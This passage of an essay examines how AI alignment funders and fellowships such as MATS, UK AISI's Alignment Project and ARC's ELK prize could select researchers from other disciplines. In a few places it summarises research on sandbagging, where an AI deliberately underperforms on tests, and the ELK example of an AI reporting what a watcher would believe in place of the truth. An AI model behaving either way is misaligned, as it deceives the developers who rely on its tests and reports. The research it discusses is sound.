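The bigger obstacle is that the value of an alignment grant often depends on who holds it. In *Thoughts on Gender-Blind Reviews in Astronomy*, the physicist Chad Orzel observes that Hubble's applicants want data from a shared instrument they don't have to know how to operate, whereas expertise probably matters more in his own field, experimental atomic physics. A reviewer interviewed for *Non-Financial Conflicts of Interest in Academic Grant Evaluation*, a French study, complained that without names he couldn't tell whether a team with a well-written proposal had the resources to carry it out. Many AI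 safety grants to individuals pay somebody to think about a problem for six months or a year, and the plan will probably change after a few weeks. A funder who doesn't know whose plan it is has little to go on, and has no staff scientists to step in if the project turns out to be infeasible.

Anonymous review would suit requests for computing power much better. Asking for time on a cluster to run a specific experiment is much like asking for telescope time. Berkowitz reports that Australia's national supercomputing centre joined a trial of dual-anonymous review in 2020. Under anonymous review, the economist who wants to test how AI models bargain could compete fairly for cluster time.

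Funders could also adopt Hubble's order of review without the rest of its system. The ARM Fund's managers already score each application. They could score the plan with the name removed, then read about the applicant and score it again. The difference between the two scores would show applicants how much their record had counted. This wouldn't work for FAR.AI, whose applicants get in because somebody has named them.

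A sufficiency rule is probably easier to adopt, because it lets the funder see who is applying. To apply it, reviewers need a plan specific enough to show what expertise the work requires, and a 300-word expression of interest usually isn't. The rule's effect also depends on who decides what is sufficient. If a panel of alignment researchers takes "sufficient" to mean having published alignment papers, the economist is at the same disadvantage as before.

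Before holding a lottery, a funder would have to remove safety projects that could do harm, for instance by making dangerous capabilities easier to build, and would need to know who the applicants were to judge some of them. In fellowships, a mentor who must spend hours each week with a fellow may put in less effort for someone picked by lot. MATS could limit the draw to people its mentors have already agreed to take, and draw between the last few to get offers and the first few on the waitlist.

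## Can work tests, trial grants and contests replace a track record?

Anonymous review and lotteries help newcomers by making selectors rely less on what they know about people. Work tests, trial grants and contests can also help, by giving selectors new evidence about people whose existing evidence is thin or comes from another field. A work test is a task resembling the job, which the selector sets and grades. A trial grant pays somebody for a few months to find out whether they can do the work, and a contest pays whoever solves a published problem. In the earlier model of a fair selector, a demanding test raised a newcomer's chance of admission from 1.3% to 9.0%.

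The new evidence takes time or money to produce. A work test mostly takes applicants' time, funders pay for a trial grant, and most of the effort in a contest comes from entrants who lose and are not paid for it.

### The tests MATS sets

All applicants to MATS's winter 2027 programme took a 20-minute reasoning test and wrote two long answers. Empirical-track applicants who passed this stage then took one or two standard assessments of technical skill and *research taste* (judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing). The coding assessment takes three to five hours. Mentors could add their own interviews and tests afterwards.

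Applicants in the other tracks went straight to choosing streams, so a philosopher or economist applying through theory or policy has one less chance to make up for a missing track record.

MATS first analysed a research-taste test in summer 2026. Applicants had to assess a fictional line of research involving nanobots, and 393 of the 791 empirical applicants who reached the streams took the test. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* gives the results by grade.

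| Grade | Applicants | Share whom at least one stream ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI tools | 24 | 12% |

The test, a short exercise about an imaginary problem, predicted who made a ranked list about as well as the central score, which was based on everything else in the application. Among the same people, the AUC was 0.63 for the test and 0.62 for the score. The two measures had almost no correlation (0.03), so the test gave streams information that the score did not. According to MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, adding the test to the score raised the AUC from 0.62 to 0.67, although the confidence interval just includes no improvement. Adding years of involvement in AI safety raised it by only about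 0.01.

That is promising for newcomers, because they can do well on a made-up problem without having the right papers. But in summer 2026 applicants took the test after the central score had already removed most of them, so a physicist with excellent research taste and a heavily discounted record usually had no chance to show it. A test can replace a record only if it comes before the cut that uses the record. The winter 2027 process moved the assessments earlier, before applicants choose streams, which should help if MATS gives them enough weight.

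As with the central score, there were no mentor ratings yet to show whether people with high taste scores became better fellows. Streams also seem to have seen the grades, so part of the pattern in the table may be streams following them. The older coding test had looked promising in the same way, but it didn't predict mentors' ratings.

A writing test for policy and governance applicants did worse. MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* covers 82 people who took it. The 16 whom streams ranked and the 66 whom they didn't had the same average score, 3.2, and the same median. (The commentary claims that the ranked applicants scored visibly higher.)

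A badly chosen test can also shut out the people it was meant to let in. One possible example is the five-hour engineering test that Anthropic and OpenAI's joint stream set for 87 applicants. In MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, applicants who scored above the median on the test tended to have lower marks for mathematics, with an AUC of 0.34. Some of this is probably due to the earlier selection, which admitted people who were strong in either mathematics or engineering. But a mathematician who would make a good theorist could easily fail a test like this, and a selector would record the failure as objective evidence.

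### Twelve hours, then five weeks

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, runs his own selection process alongside the central one at MATS. Nanda (2025), in *I am looking for people who want to be supervised by me*, explains that he wants the most promising people, "not those who look best on paper". His process has three steps:

1. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice. They send him a write-up with a short summary.
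2. About 32 of them join a paid online phase of five weeks. They spend three weeks preparing, part-time, and two weeks working full-time on a research project in pairs.
3. The eight or so with the best projects join him for 12 weeks in person to write a paper.

The summer 2026 round kept the same numbers. Ha (2025) announced it in *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!*, sent to a mathematics mailing list.

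In that round, 23 of Nanda's trainees also went through the central process. Only nine scored high enough to advance, with an average of 2.87. The other 14 averaged 2.12 and fell short, but they reached the streams anyway. Streams ranked five of the nine (56%) and eight of the 14 (57%), so the central score made no visible difference among trainees Nanda had already picked.

This is the clearest sign in the MATS data that the central score excludes people who would do well on an intensive test. But the sample is tiny, and MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* warns that Nanda may have done some of the ranking. If he ranked all eight, the result shows only that he agreed with his own earlier choice. If other mentors ranked them, they independently found something the score missed. MATS concludes that the score correctly identified the 14 as below the bar, but anyone with a low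 score is below the bar, so this doesn't show whether the bar was in the right place.

MATS also let 14 people through because they had scored in the top 10% on the coding test. Streams ranked five of them but none of the 14 lowest-scoring people who had advanced in the normal way, so MATS judged that the coding route had added clear value. That comparison is too generous to the coding route. The 14 lowest scorers averaged 0.06 out of 4, probably because their files had marks missing, while the people on the coding route averaged 2.55, slightly above the average for everyone who reached the streams. Streams ranked 19% of that larger group, and at that rate they would rank five or more out of 14 by chance about one time in nine.

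Nanda's process admits people without a field-specific record. In the summer 2025 cohort, five of his eight fellows had almost no interpretability experience. The 33 fellows whose backgrounds he lists, from four cohorts, include seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a former entrepreneur. Thirteen were students or postdocs in machine learning, and only two came from research in another science, a physics doctoral student and a neuroscience postdoc. The process seems to work better for beginners and engineers than for researchers from other disciplines, though it's hard to be sure without figures on who applied. The test requires running experiments on language models, which is more familiar work for a software engineer than for a historian.

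Nearly all of Nanda's recent fellows have published a conference paper as joint first author. These fellows had passed two rounds of selection and had an unusually experienced supervisor, so their success is weak evidence of how well the 12-hour test works by itself. Nanda calls his assessments "super noisy".

### Unpaid hours and AI help

If 400 people applied for Nanda's eight places, they would spend at least 4,800 hours on the task, or 600 hours for each place. He has tried to design the task so that people learn from it whether or not they get in, and reports that some unsuccessful applicants enjoyed it enough to pursue research. But only people who can find 12 free hours get these benefits. Someone with a full-time job and small children may find it easier to submit an existing publication list than to make time for the test.

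Ordinary MATS applications take a lot of time too. One successful applicant for autumn 2026, who had papers in mathematics and automated planning but no machine learning on their CV, estimated spending 35 to 40 hours. The standard tests took only about four hours, and most of the rest went on written answers for nine streams, eight of which rejected them. The applicant got into a stream at OpenAI despite a poor score on the coding test, and thought one of the written answers had got them the interview.

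A selector can reduce the burden on applicants by keeping the unpaid part short and paying shortlisted people for anything longer. Nanda pays for his five-week phase but not for the 12 hours. Shortlisted applicants to the MATS Residency, a separate programme, get either an interview or a paid work test.

AI tools cause a different problem, because a selector can't see who did the work. In the summer 2026 taste test, the 24 people flagged for misusing AI averaged 64.2 points, almost the same as those graded as exceeding expectations (64.4). The score alone couldn't separate the two groups, so anyone who misused AI without getting caught probably received the top grade. Three of the 24 made a ranked list despite being flagged.

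MATS forbids applicants from using language models to write any part of an application unless a particular test allows it. MATS's *Did AI-detected text in applications hurt outcomes?* reports that staff also ran applicants' writing through a commercial detector. It found that text flagged as AI-written was already implicitly counting against applicants, and recommended a more explicit policy because an unannounced penalty is unfair to those who don't know about it.

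Nanda takes the opposite approach and strongly encourages applicants to use AI, because they would use it in the job, though he rejects write-ups that read as if a model had churned them out. This is probably the better rule for newcomers, since an economist who leaves the coding to an agent can still show her judgement in choosing and interpreting the experiment. But agents have improved greatly since he wrote that advice in 2025, so a polished write-up is now weaker evidence of what its author can do.

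Asking people to defend their work in person should help. The applicant who got into the OpenAI stream had to present an unfamiliar paper with one day's notice and answer questions about their own research ideas. That took 25 minutes of the interviewer's time, which is practical for a shortlist but not for 2,000 applicants.

### Paying people to find out

A trial grant lets someone spend several months on alignment without committing to a new career. The applicant proposes something to learn or a small project to do, the funder pays living costs, and at the end both look at the result. These grants suit people who can't do serious research in their evenings.

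Before the Long-Term Future Fund closed, one of its managers said that grants that moved smart people into AI safety from other fields were among its most valuable. Asked about a former physics student, the manager said that beginners need no track record in AI safety. For people with technical doctorates, the manager talked to them and considered how impressive their work was within its own field, their credentials and references, and whether the proposal showed that they understood the topic. The bar was lower than for an ordinary project grant because, if the person turned out to be good, the fund had in a sense paid for a lifetime of research.

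Suppose a trial grant costs $40,000, close to the fund's average, and one in ten recipients goes on to a research career. Each career then costs the fund $400,000 to start. If the career lasts 20 years and others pay the salary, that is $20,000 per year of research. If half of those who succeed would have entered the field anyway, the cost per added year doubles. If instead powerful AI arrives soon and only the next three years matter, the $20,000 rises to about $133,000. The case for trial grants is therefore strongest for people who have no other way in and can become useful quickly.

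Trials also help a funder decide who should get more money. Suppose two years of support costs $200,000 and one newcomer in ten would turn out to be a strong researcher. A funder with $2 million that commits to two years upfront can support ten people and expect to find one strong researcher.

Suppose the funder pays $40,000 for the first five months instead, and continues only with people who do well. If 80% of the strong researchers pass this trial and 20% of the others do, the share who pass is

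0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

The average cost per person is $40,000 + 0.26 × $160,000, or $81,600. The same $2 million now pays for about 24 trials, and the funder supports two strong researchers for the full two years instead of one. Across these trials, the funder turns away an average of about 0.5 strong researchers because they had a bad trial.

Under these assumptions, staging beats committing at the start only if at least 37% of strong researchers pass the trial. Entrants from other disciplines could fall below that. If they need a year to learn the field, perhaps only 30% of the strong ones will pass after five months, and the funder would find 0.8 strong researchers where a two-year commitment would have found one. A trial that works well for a computer science graduate could be too short for an economist. The funder could give the economist longer, or judge her progress instead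 of her output.

Trial grants have other weaknesses. Using the checklist, the manager would still favour the economist over the graduate. The economist also takes a bigger risk in a trial, since she may have to leave a secure job for a grant that ends in a few months. A grantee who works alone gets little feedback, so after a disappointing trial neither the grantee nor the funder can easily tell whether the cause was poor ability or poor supervision.

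There is little good data on what trial grantees went on to do, but Nanda's five-week phase, which works much like a very short trial grant, offers a little. In the summer 2025 round, about 24 people didn't make it to the final phase. Five people who stopped there found other MATS mentors through taking part, and Nanda helped eight to ten write papers based on their projects. The median participant rated the phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done with their time. Another mentor, Arthur Conmy, said he would interview people from the summer 2026 phase whom Nanda couldn't take. A trial can thus be worth more than its organiser's own hiring would suggest, because other selectors can use the evidence it produces.

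### Open contests and solvers from distant fields

In a contest, the sponsor publishes a problem and a prize, anyone may enter, and judges can assess a solution without knowing who sent it. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009), in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, studied 166 such contests on InnoCentive, a website where companies post scientific problems that their own laboratories have mostly failed to solve. The 26 firms that posted the problems offered prizes averaging about $30,000 and chose the winners blind.

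In total, 993 people submitted solutions, and the firms declared 49 of the 166 problems solved. Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed the people who had submitted and got 320 usable replies. They asked each solver how far the problem was from their expertise, from 1 (inside their field) to 7 (outside it). After adjusting for hours worked, familiarity with the problem and who chose to enter, they found that people whose expertise was further from the problem were more likely to win. In one case, a company couldn't explain a toxic effect in its research even after consulting specialists, and a protein crystallographer solved the problem with methods that were routine in her field.

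The effect was modest, though. Jeppesen and Lakhani estimated a 3.3% increase in the odds of winning for each step on the scale, which would compound to about 21% from one end to the other. The result was barely statistically significant, and lost significance when they left out people who had worked in teams. The average answer was 2.9, so most entrants were working in or near their own field. The solvers also rated the distance themselves, and a winner may remember a problem as further from their field than it was.

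These results need not contradict the pivot penalty, because an outsider with a ready-made method for one hard problem is in a much better position than one who has to build a research career in a new field. InnoCentive's entrants had read the problem and decided that they had something to offer, and Jeppesen and Lakhani suspect that people whose fields were very distant from the problem never entered. Nearly three quarters of the winners built at least partly on solutions that they or others had already developed. The firms' own specialists had also already tried the problems, so those that remained were ones on which the field's usual methods had failed.

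Contests are cheap for sponsors, who pay only for success, but they take entrants a lot of time. Winners reported working 112 hours on average, and other entrants 33. Each problem attracted about ten submissions, or roughly 1,640 in all, of which 75 (under 5%) won anything. If the average of 43 hours is typical, entrants put in about 70,000 hours, or 35 years of full-time work. People who need a steady income can't afford many attempts.

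### Contests in alignment

There have been several AI safety contests. The wiki page *2017 2019 AI Alignment Prize* records four rounds of one prize, which drew 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries and together rewarded 17 people. The organisers blamed the prize's decline on a lack of prestige and the time it took them to run. One observer thought that every winner was already working on alignment or had financial support that left them free to do so. A winner from the third round replied that he had been doing coursework and research on designing molecules, and had developed his entry in his spare time. The prize therefore reached at least one person from another discipline, but it mostly seems to have rewarded people already in the field.

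Another participant in that discussion suggested splitting the prize in two. One part would offer prestige, as prizes do in other fields. The other would run continuously and pay for any entry above a certain standard, minus any salary or grants the entrant had already received for the work. That would direct the money toward people without funding, but it would require asking every winner about their income.

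A larger contest followed in 2022, when the Alignment Research Center, a small theoretical research group, offered prizes for ideas on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), or getting an AI to report what it knows. In the standard example, an AI guards a diamond using a camera, and a thief puts a fake picture in front of the lens. The honest report would be that the diamond is gone. But an AI trained on human judgements might learn to report whatever a person watching the camera would believe, which matches the honest report until somebody tampers with the camera. The group's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required each entry to describe a training method that would survive every counterexample the group had already published.

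The contest received 197 proposals. The Alignment Research Center awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, totalling $274,000. It was surprised by how many good entries it got, and several contained ideas that were new to it. But most explored approaches it had already considered, so the contest was only moderately successful as a search for new ideas. It may have been better at finding people, since someone who independently reaches the same ideas as a specialist group has shown some aptitude for the work.

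Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists the people who won the first $70,000, out of 25 entrants, but doesn't give their backgrounds. Neither announcement shows how many winners were new to alignment or stayed in it, which a funder would most want to know before using a contest to recruit.

An economist can win a contest about AI if the question suits economics. In 2023, Open Philanthropy held a contest for essays that might change its views about AI, and gave one of two $50,000 first prizes to Basil Halperin, Zachary Mazlish and Trevor Chow. Their essay used economics to argue that financial markets weren't expecting transformative AI within 30 years.

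### How much of alignment can a judge check?

Jeppesen and Lakhani argue that a sponsor must be able to say in advance what counts as a solution. A contest can be very large when a computer can check the entries. In 2025, ARC Prize, a contest about general reasoning unrelated to the Alignment Research Center, scored 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams against a hidden set of problems. The Alignment Research Center had to judge the 197 proposals in its own contest by argument. It admitted that many decisions were fuzzy and that its standards differed slightly between the two halves of the contest, and it warned that failing to win was not a consistent sign of a proposal's value.

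Its rules still made an open-ended problem partly checkable. Judges may be unable to prove that a training method works, but they can refute it by finding one case where it would go wrong. For example, some entrants proposed penalising an AI if its answers changed sharply when its internal picture of the world changed only slightly. The judges replied that an AI might store what it knows as sentences, in which adding the word "not" is a tiny change that reverses the meaning. A proposal won a prize if it forced the judges to find a new objection like this one. Nobody solved the problem, and the prizes went to proposals that failed in interesting ways.

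Parts of alignment research are well suited to contests. A sponsor can plant a hidden goal in a model and ask people to find it, or ask for inputs that get past a safeguard, and can check either kind of answer quickly. Contests can also ask people to prove or disprove mathematical conjectures. But a contest can't easily test whether a training method will keep a much more capable system honest, because no such system exists to try it on. It also can't test whether someone will choose good problems over several years, which is mostly what employers and people who award fellowships want to know.

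AI systems can practise and improve fastest on problems whose answers can be checked quickly and reliably. A sponsor who runs a contest that a computer can score may therefore soon learn more about entrants' AI tools than about the entrants. A contest with human judges is harder to win with AI tools, but it takes up the time of experts, who are scarce.

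## Do programmes that recruit from other disciplines work?

Some programmes look for people in other disciplines instead of waiting for them to apply. Most give researchers credit for a record earned elsewhere, then pair them with a mentor, co-author or adviser who knows the new field. These programmes have attracted impressive people and produced some good research. But they seldom compare their recruits with similar people who didn't get in, so it's hard to tell how much of this success the programmes caused.

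The earlier model of a fair selector suggests why the method should work. The economist's skill at auction theory had a correlation of only 0.5 with skill at alignment, so she passed 2.3% of the time. Suppose a partner helps her choose a problem, tells her what others have tried and catches her beginner's mistakes. The project's success then depends more on the skill she has already shown. If the correlation rises to 0.8 (again an illustrative figure), her record is as informative as seven alignment papers would be, and she passes 10.6% of the time under the same standard, close to the incumbent's 11.0%. But a partner doesn't improve the graduate's chances, because she has no record for the selector to consider.

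### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from governments, companies and charities. This was a large sum for the field. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before. The fund later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

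UK AISI wrote its research agenda for people who had never worked on alignment. AISI's *Our priority research areas* describes questions organised by discipline and suggests that readers go straight to their own, so an economist could begin with problems that looked familiar. In *The Alignment Project Research Agenda*, AISI explains that it also deliberately chose areas it thought AI safety researchers underrated.

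UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields including mathematics, economics, learning theory and cognitive science. The average grant was about £450,000.

Each shortlisted applicant worked for three or four weeks with a research sponsor, an expert whom AISI assigned to advise on the proposal's research question, methods, risks and budget. Sponsors didn't sit on the final panel, so they couldn't argue for projects they had helped to write.

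This help came too late for most applicants, because about seven in eight had already been rejected at the first stage, where they had 500 words to describe the problem and their approach. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. Reviewers with so little time have a strong reason to look at who is applying. AISI gave no individual feedback to those it rejected, so an economist with a good idea and a naive description of it wouldn't have learned whether the idea or the description was the problem.

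The winners also came from fewer countries than the applicants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* reports winners from eight countries. Chance or differences in application quality could explain some of the gap, since many of the applicants' 42 countries may have sent only a few applications.

### An economist's grant and a physicist's

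Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT won a grant to apply *mechanism design* to AI. This branch of economics works out rules that lead self-interested people with private information to do what the designer wants. Auctions are a standard example, so the work is very close to our economist's own subject.

The grant has already produced a preliminary paper, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), which treats an AI system as an agent whose goals and abilities are both unknown. The paper assumes that the system can hide an ability but can't fake one it lacks. One application is to *sandbagging*, in which a system deliberately does badly on a test. In the paper's simplified model, a developer tests a system and then decides what to let it do. If more capable systems are also better aligned, the developer can do as well as if she knew each system's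 goals and abilities. If more capable systems are worse aligned, the test gives her no useful information, and her best policy is to give every system the same permissions.

That is a clear result on a problem alignment researchers care about, and it uses tools few of them have. The result is theoretical, and nobody has yet shown that real models fit its assumptions. The paper also shows how entrants get context. Its third author, Andrew Koh, has posts at Google DeepMind and Columbia, and the acknowledgements include Jacob Pfau, who worked on AISI's alignment team.

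Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, won a grant with her colleague Surya Ganguli to make the training of AI models more predictable. Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its error. A common method behaves like a ball rolling downhill with friction, and its stopping point is hard to predict. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed a method without friction, called Energy Conserving Descent, in which the ball gets heavier as the error falls and so slows down near good solutions. In theory, a formula from physics then gives the probability that the ball ends up in each region.

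The method had done poorly on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) traced this to a symmetry. Rotating certain parameters together leaves the model's output unchanged, and the ball can waste its energy on these rotations. Adding random biases that favour one direction removed most of the disadvantage in a model with 124 million parameters. The grant pays for larger-scale tests and for research into whether developers could use the method to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

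This paper came out before AISI announced the award, so it is part of the track record behind the grant. Silverstein had been publishing on training methods since 2022, and Ganguli is well known for his theoretical work on neural networks, so both were experienced in machine learning though new to alignment.

### Has AISI removed the gate or moved it?

Many of the winners were eminent in their own fields. Bergemann and Morris hold named chairs, and another grant went to LawZero, the non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* names three Stanford professors who work on two of the other projects. Announcements naturally feature the most famous winners, so these examples don't show how typical such winners are, and the rules are better evidence.

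AISI invited applications from everyone, including people "just beginning to explore" the research areas. But it also asked for the team's five most relevant research outputs. Proposals had to pass all five of AISI's criteria, one of which was whether the team had the expertise, experience and track record to deliver. A strong idea couldn't make up for failing that criterion, so some kind of track record was close to a condition of entry. The rule resembles NIH's new test of whether a team's expertise is sufficient, although AISI didn't say how much was enough.

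UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) includes a question about whether career changers without much research experience could apply. AISI replied that approval was less likely without evidence of "successfully delivering work in the field". If "the field" meant alignment, this would have ruled out many of the people AISI was trying to attract. Judging by the winners, AISI probably accepted work in a relevant discipline.

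Other rules kept out beginners. Lead applicants needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which excluded most doctoral students. Grants didn't cover training, because AISI expected teams to have the necessary skills already. Independent researchers could apply, and AISI offered to find some of them a host, but they had to show they could complete their projects.

AISI thus made entry much easier for the economist but hardly any easier for the graduate. The graduate could still get in indirectly, because a grant could pay the salary of a student or postdoc working on the project. A professor who had just entered alignment would then decide which beginners could join the project.

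### The second round

In February 2026, UK AISI announced that applications for a second round would open that summer. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason, though AISI expected to offer other academic grants. It also reported that the first round had awarded more than £27 million, the whole amount announced in February, so the money may have run out.

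Some of the people behind the project have also left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and members of its alignment team are among the founders of Resolution, a new non-profit that will work on alignment theory and on automating alignment research. It hopes to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Resolution plans to hire experienced researchers and has no current plans to recruit people who need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that this may reduce opportunities for beginners, and that healthy fields depend on new generations for new ideas.

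An irregular programme is a particular problem for people in other disciplines because, unlike alignment researchers, they may not hear about the next call. An economist who spent the spring preparing an application for a round that never opened may go back to their previous research.

Results from the first round are only beginning to appear. Besides the economists' paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) credits the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. AISI hasn't published an evaluation, and it would be too early for one.

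### A neuroscientist and a physicist look inside a transformer

Principles of Intelligence, formerly called PIBBSS, has recruited from other disciplines since 2022. Its summer fellowship gives researchers in subjects such as biology, neuroscience, physics, economics and philosophy about three months with a mentor from AI safety. The premise is that people who study intelligent behaviour in brains, markets or ecosystems may know something useful about AI. The organisation has also supported some researchers for longer, as affiliates.

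One of these affiliates was Adam Shai, a neuroscientist. With the physicist Paul Riechers, he used *computational mechanics*, a theory of prediction that physicists had been developing since the 1980s, to work out what a language model should represent internally.

A simple example shows the idea. Somebody is tossing one of two hidden coins. Coin A lands heads 80% of the time and coin B 40%, and an observer starts out thinking that either is equally likely. After one head, the chance that it is coin A is

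0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4) = 67%

If the tosser then secretly swaps the coins with 10% probability, the chance becomes 0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.1, or 63%. This is the observer's *belief state*. It contains all the information from past tosses that helps predict future ones, and the observer updates it after each new toss.

With three hidden possibilities, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so it can be drawn as a point in a triangle. For some processes, the points an ideal observer could reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales. In a paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, Shai, Riechers and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next symbol from such a process, without ever showing it the hidden states. They then looked for a linear map from the network's internal activity to the triangle and found the predicted fractal.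 The fractal wasn't there before training and became sharper as training went on.

They also tested a process in which different belief states can give the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for later ones. The network represented these states differently, so a model trained only to predict the next symbol had stored information about later symbols too. This is useful for safety because researchers trying to learn what a model is thinking usually have to search its activity without knowing what shape to look for. Here, a theory had predicted the shape in advance. However, the researchers had built the process themselves and knew its hidden states, which nobody knows for ordinary text.

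Shai and Riechers later founded Simplex, a research organisation that Resolution's founders name as one of the excellent groups in alignment theory. Their work is a good example of entrants bringing in an idea the field lacked, but it's less clear which programme deserves the credit. Shai had started the work on a separate grant before joining PIBBSS, and Riechers was a MATS fellow for part of the time. Each of these funders can list the same paper among its successes, and both men might have entered the field without any one of them.

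### An entry route for people who can code

The Anthropic Fellows Program pays people to spend about four months on a safety project with a mentor from Anthropic. For the 2026 rounds, Anthropic told applicants that they did not need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. They had to be fluent in Python and have a strong technical background, for instance in computer science, mathematics, physics or security.

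These requirements and the Alignment Project's suit different people. Our graduate can qualify if she programs well, but the economist with forty papers may not. Larkin also lists a newer Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders. The company therefore now has separate routes for beginners and senior people.

Anthropic has reported that more than 80% of its first cohort of fellows produced papers and more than 40% joined the company full-time. The second figure is impressive because Anthropic had watched these people work for months before hiring them. But it doesn't show how well the programme serves newcomers, since some fellows already had experience in machine learning. The programme is also very selective, and some fellows would probably have found safety jobs anyway.

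### How other sciences help people change fields

Several science funders have schemes designed for people who want to move.

| Scheme | Whom it is for | How the entrant learns the new field |
|---|---|---|
| Simons Foundation Pivot Fellowship | Established researchers moving to a new discipline | A year in a mentor's research group |
| Human Frontier Science Program cross-disciplinary fellowship | Recent PhDs from outside the life sciences who want to work in biology | Up to three years in a host laboratory |
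| NIH Stephen I. Katz award | Early-career biomedical researchers changing direction | The scheme itself provides no mentor |

The Simons fellowship comes closest to what our economist needs. It pays a senior researcher's salary while she becomes a student again for a while. Fellows can then apply for a larger grant, of up to $1.5 million over five years, to do research in the new discipline. That gives an entrant from a distant field time to catch up, which a short trial grant may not. The Human Frontier fellowship gives people even longer, but only early in their careers, when they have less to lose by moving.

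NIH designed the Katz award around a different obstacle, the lack of preliminary data, meaning early results that suggest the project will work. Applicants for NIH's standard research grants usually include such data, but someone who has just changed direction doesn't have any and would need money to get some. NIH therefore barred all Katz applicants from including preliminary data and wouldn't review an application that contained any. This removed one field-specific advantage, but panels still knew who the applicant was and saw her CV. Like anonymous review, the ban also took away useful information about whether the project was feasible.

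Alignment funders could copy this rule fairly easily. Asking for early experimental results favours applicants who already have computing power and collaborators in the field. But with coding agents, a newcomer can now produce some early results with few resources, so the rule may help newcomers less than it would in biology.

### The Rockefeller Foundation and molecular biology

The best-known historical case began in 1932, when the mathematician Warren Weaver took charge of the natural sciences at the Rockefeller Foundation. He believed that the methods of physics and chemistry could now be applied to biology, and spent much of the foundation's money on people who could apply them. In 1938 he called the resulting field "molecular biology".

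Max Delbrück, a young German physicist, went to the California Institute of Technology in 1937 on a Rockefeller fellowship to study genetics. There he met Emory Ellis, a biochemist who was already growing viruses that infect bacteria, and saw that Ellis's experimental system was simple enough to treat quantitatively. In 1939 they published a classic paper on how these viruses multiply, and Delbrück shared a Nobel Prize in 1969 for the work that followed. The Rockefeller Foundation also helped Linus Pauling, by then a leading chemist, to turn towards proteins.

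The geneticist George Beadle later counted 18 Nobel laureates from 1954 to 1965 whose work involved molecular biology, and found that 15 had received Rockefeller support, starting on average about 19 years before the prize. His count includes only prizewinners, so it leaves out the physicists who took Rockefeller money and contributed little to biology. It also doesn't show what the laureates would have done without the support. The foundation funded so many leading scientists that it would have backed some future laureates under almost any policy. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation's role in creating molecular biology had been exaggerated.

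### Do entrants have enough context, and do they care enough?

Recruits from other disciplines may solve a neat problem from their own field and call it alignment. Resolution's founders argue that research depends on knowing which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that people acquire this judgement through long experience and intensive mentoring. An economist who talks to a sponsor for four weeks, and perhaps once a month after that, gets much less of both. The pivot penalty suggests that the risk is real.

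A partner who works on the project every day should help more than an adviser. The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) follows this model. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to do so. The founders present their record in cryptography as their main qualification, because cryptographers learned to define vague ideas such as secrecy precisely and then to build systems that met those definitions. The institute is too new to have shown that the same can be done for AI.

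Another worry is that entrants don't care much about safety. They may relabel research they would have done anyway, leave when the grant ends, or make AI more powerful without making it safer. Silverstein and colleagues give some grounds for the last concern when they open their paper by saying that it is of interest to improve transformers "in order to further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". A more efficient and predictable training method could help safety, but developers might take advantage only of its efficiency.

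Researchers who are strongly committed to safety can also end up speeding up AI. Irving played an important early part in establishing reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Resolution's founders call it today's primary alignment technique, but the technique also helped turn language models into commercial products. To avoid funding work that mainly speeds up AI, a funder has to examine what the project would make possible, and asking about the applicant's motives is a poor substitute.

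How much commitment matters also depends on what work the funder is paying for. Bergemann and colleagues' theorems would be just as useful if all three went back to ordinary economics next year. AISI pays its grantees monthly in arrears, subject to reports on agreed milestones, so it doesn't have to rely entirely on their enthusiasm. Commitment matters more for someone who will choose her own problems for years without close supervision, or who may have to report that a popular safety method doesn't work.

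Commitment can also develop after people arrive. Daniel Murfet, a co-founder of Resolution, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. A selector who required proof of commitment before his first project might have turned him away. His case may not be typical, because people who stay and become leaders are better known than those who leave.

### Success stories and comparison groups

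Delbrück, Shai, Riechers and the Alignment Project's economists show that researchers from other disciplines can make useful contributions with the right partners. These cases don't show how often this happens, or whether the money would have done more good if it had gone to incumbents. The nine MATS fellows with referees from other sciences received high ratings, but chance could easily explain this.

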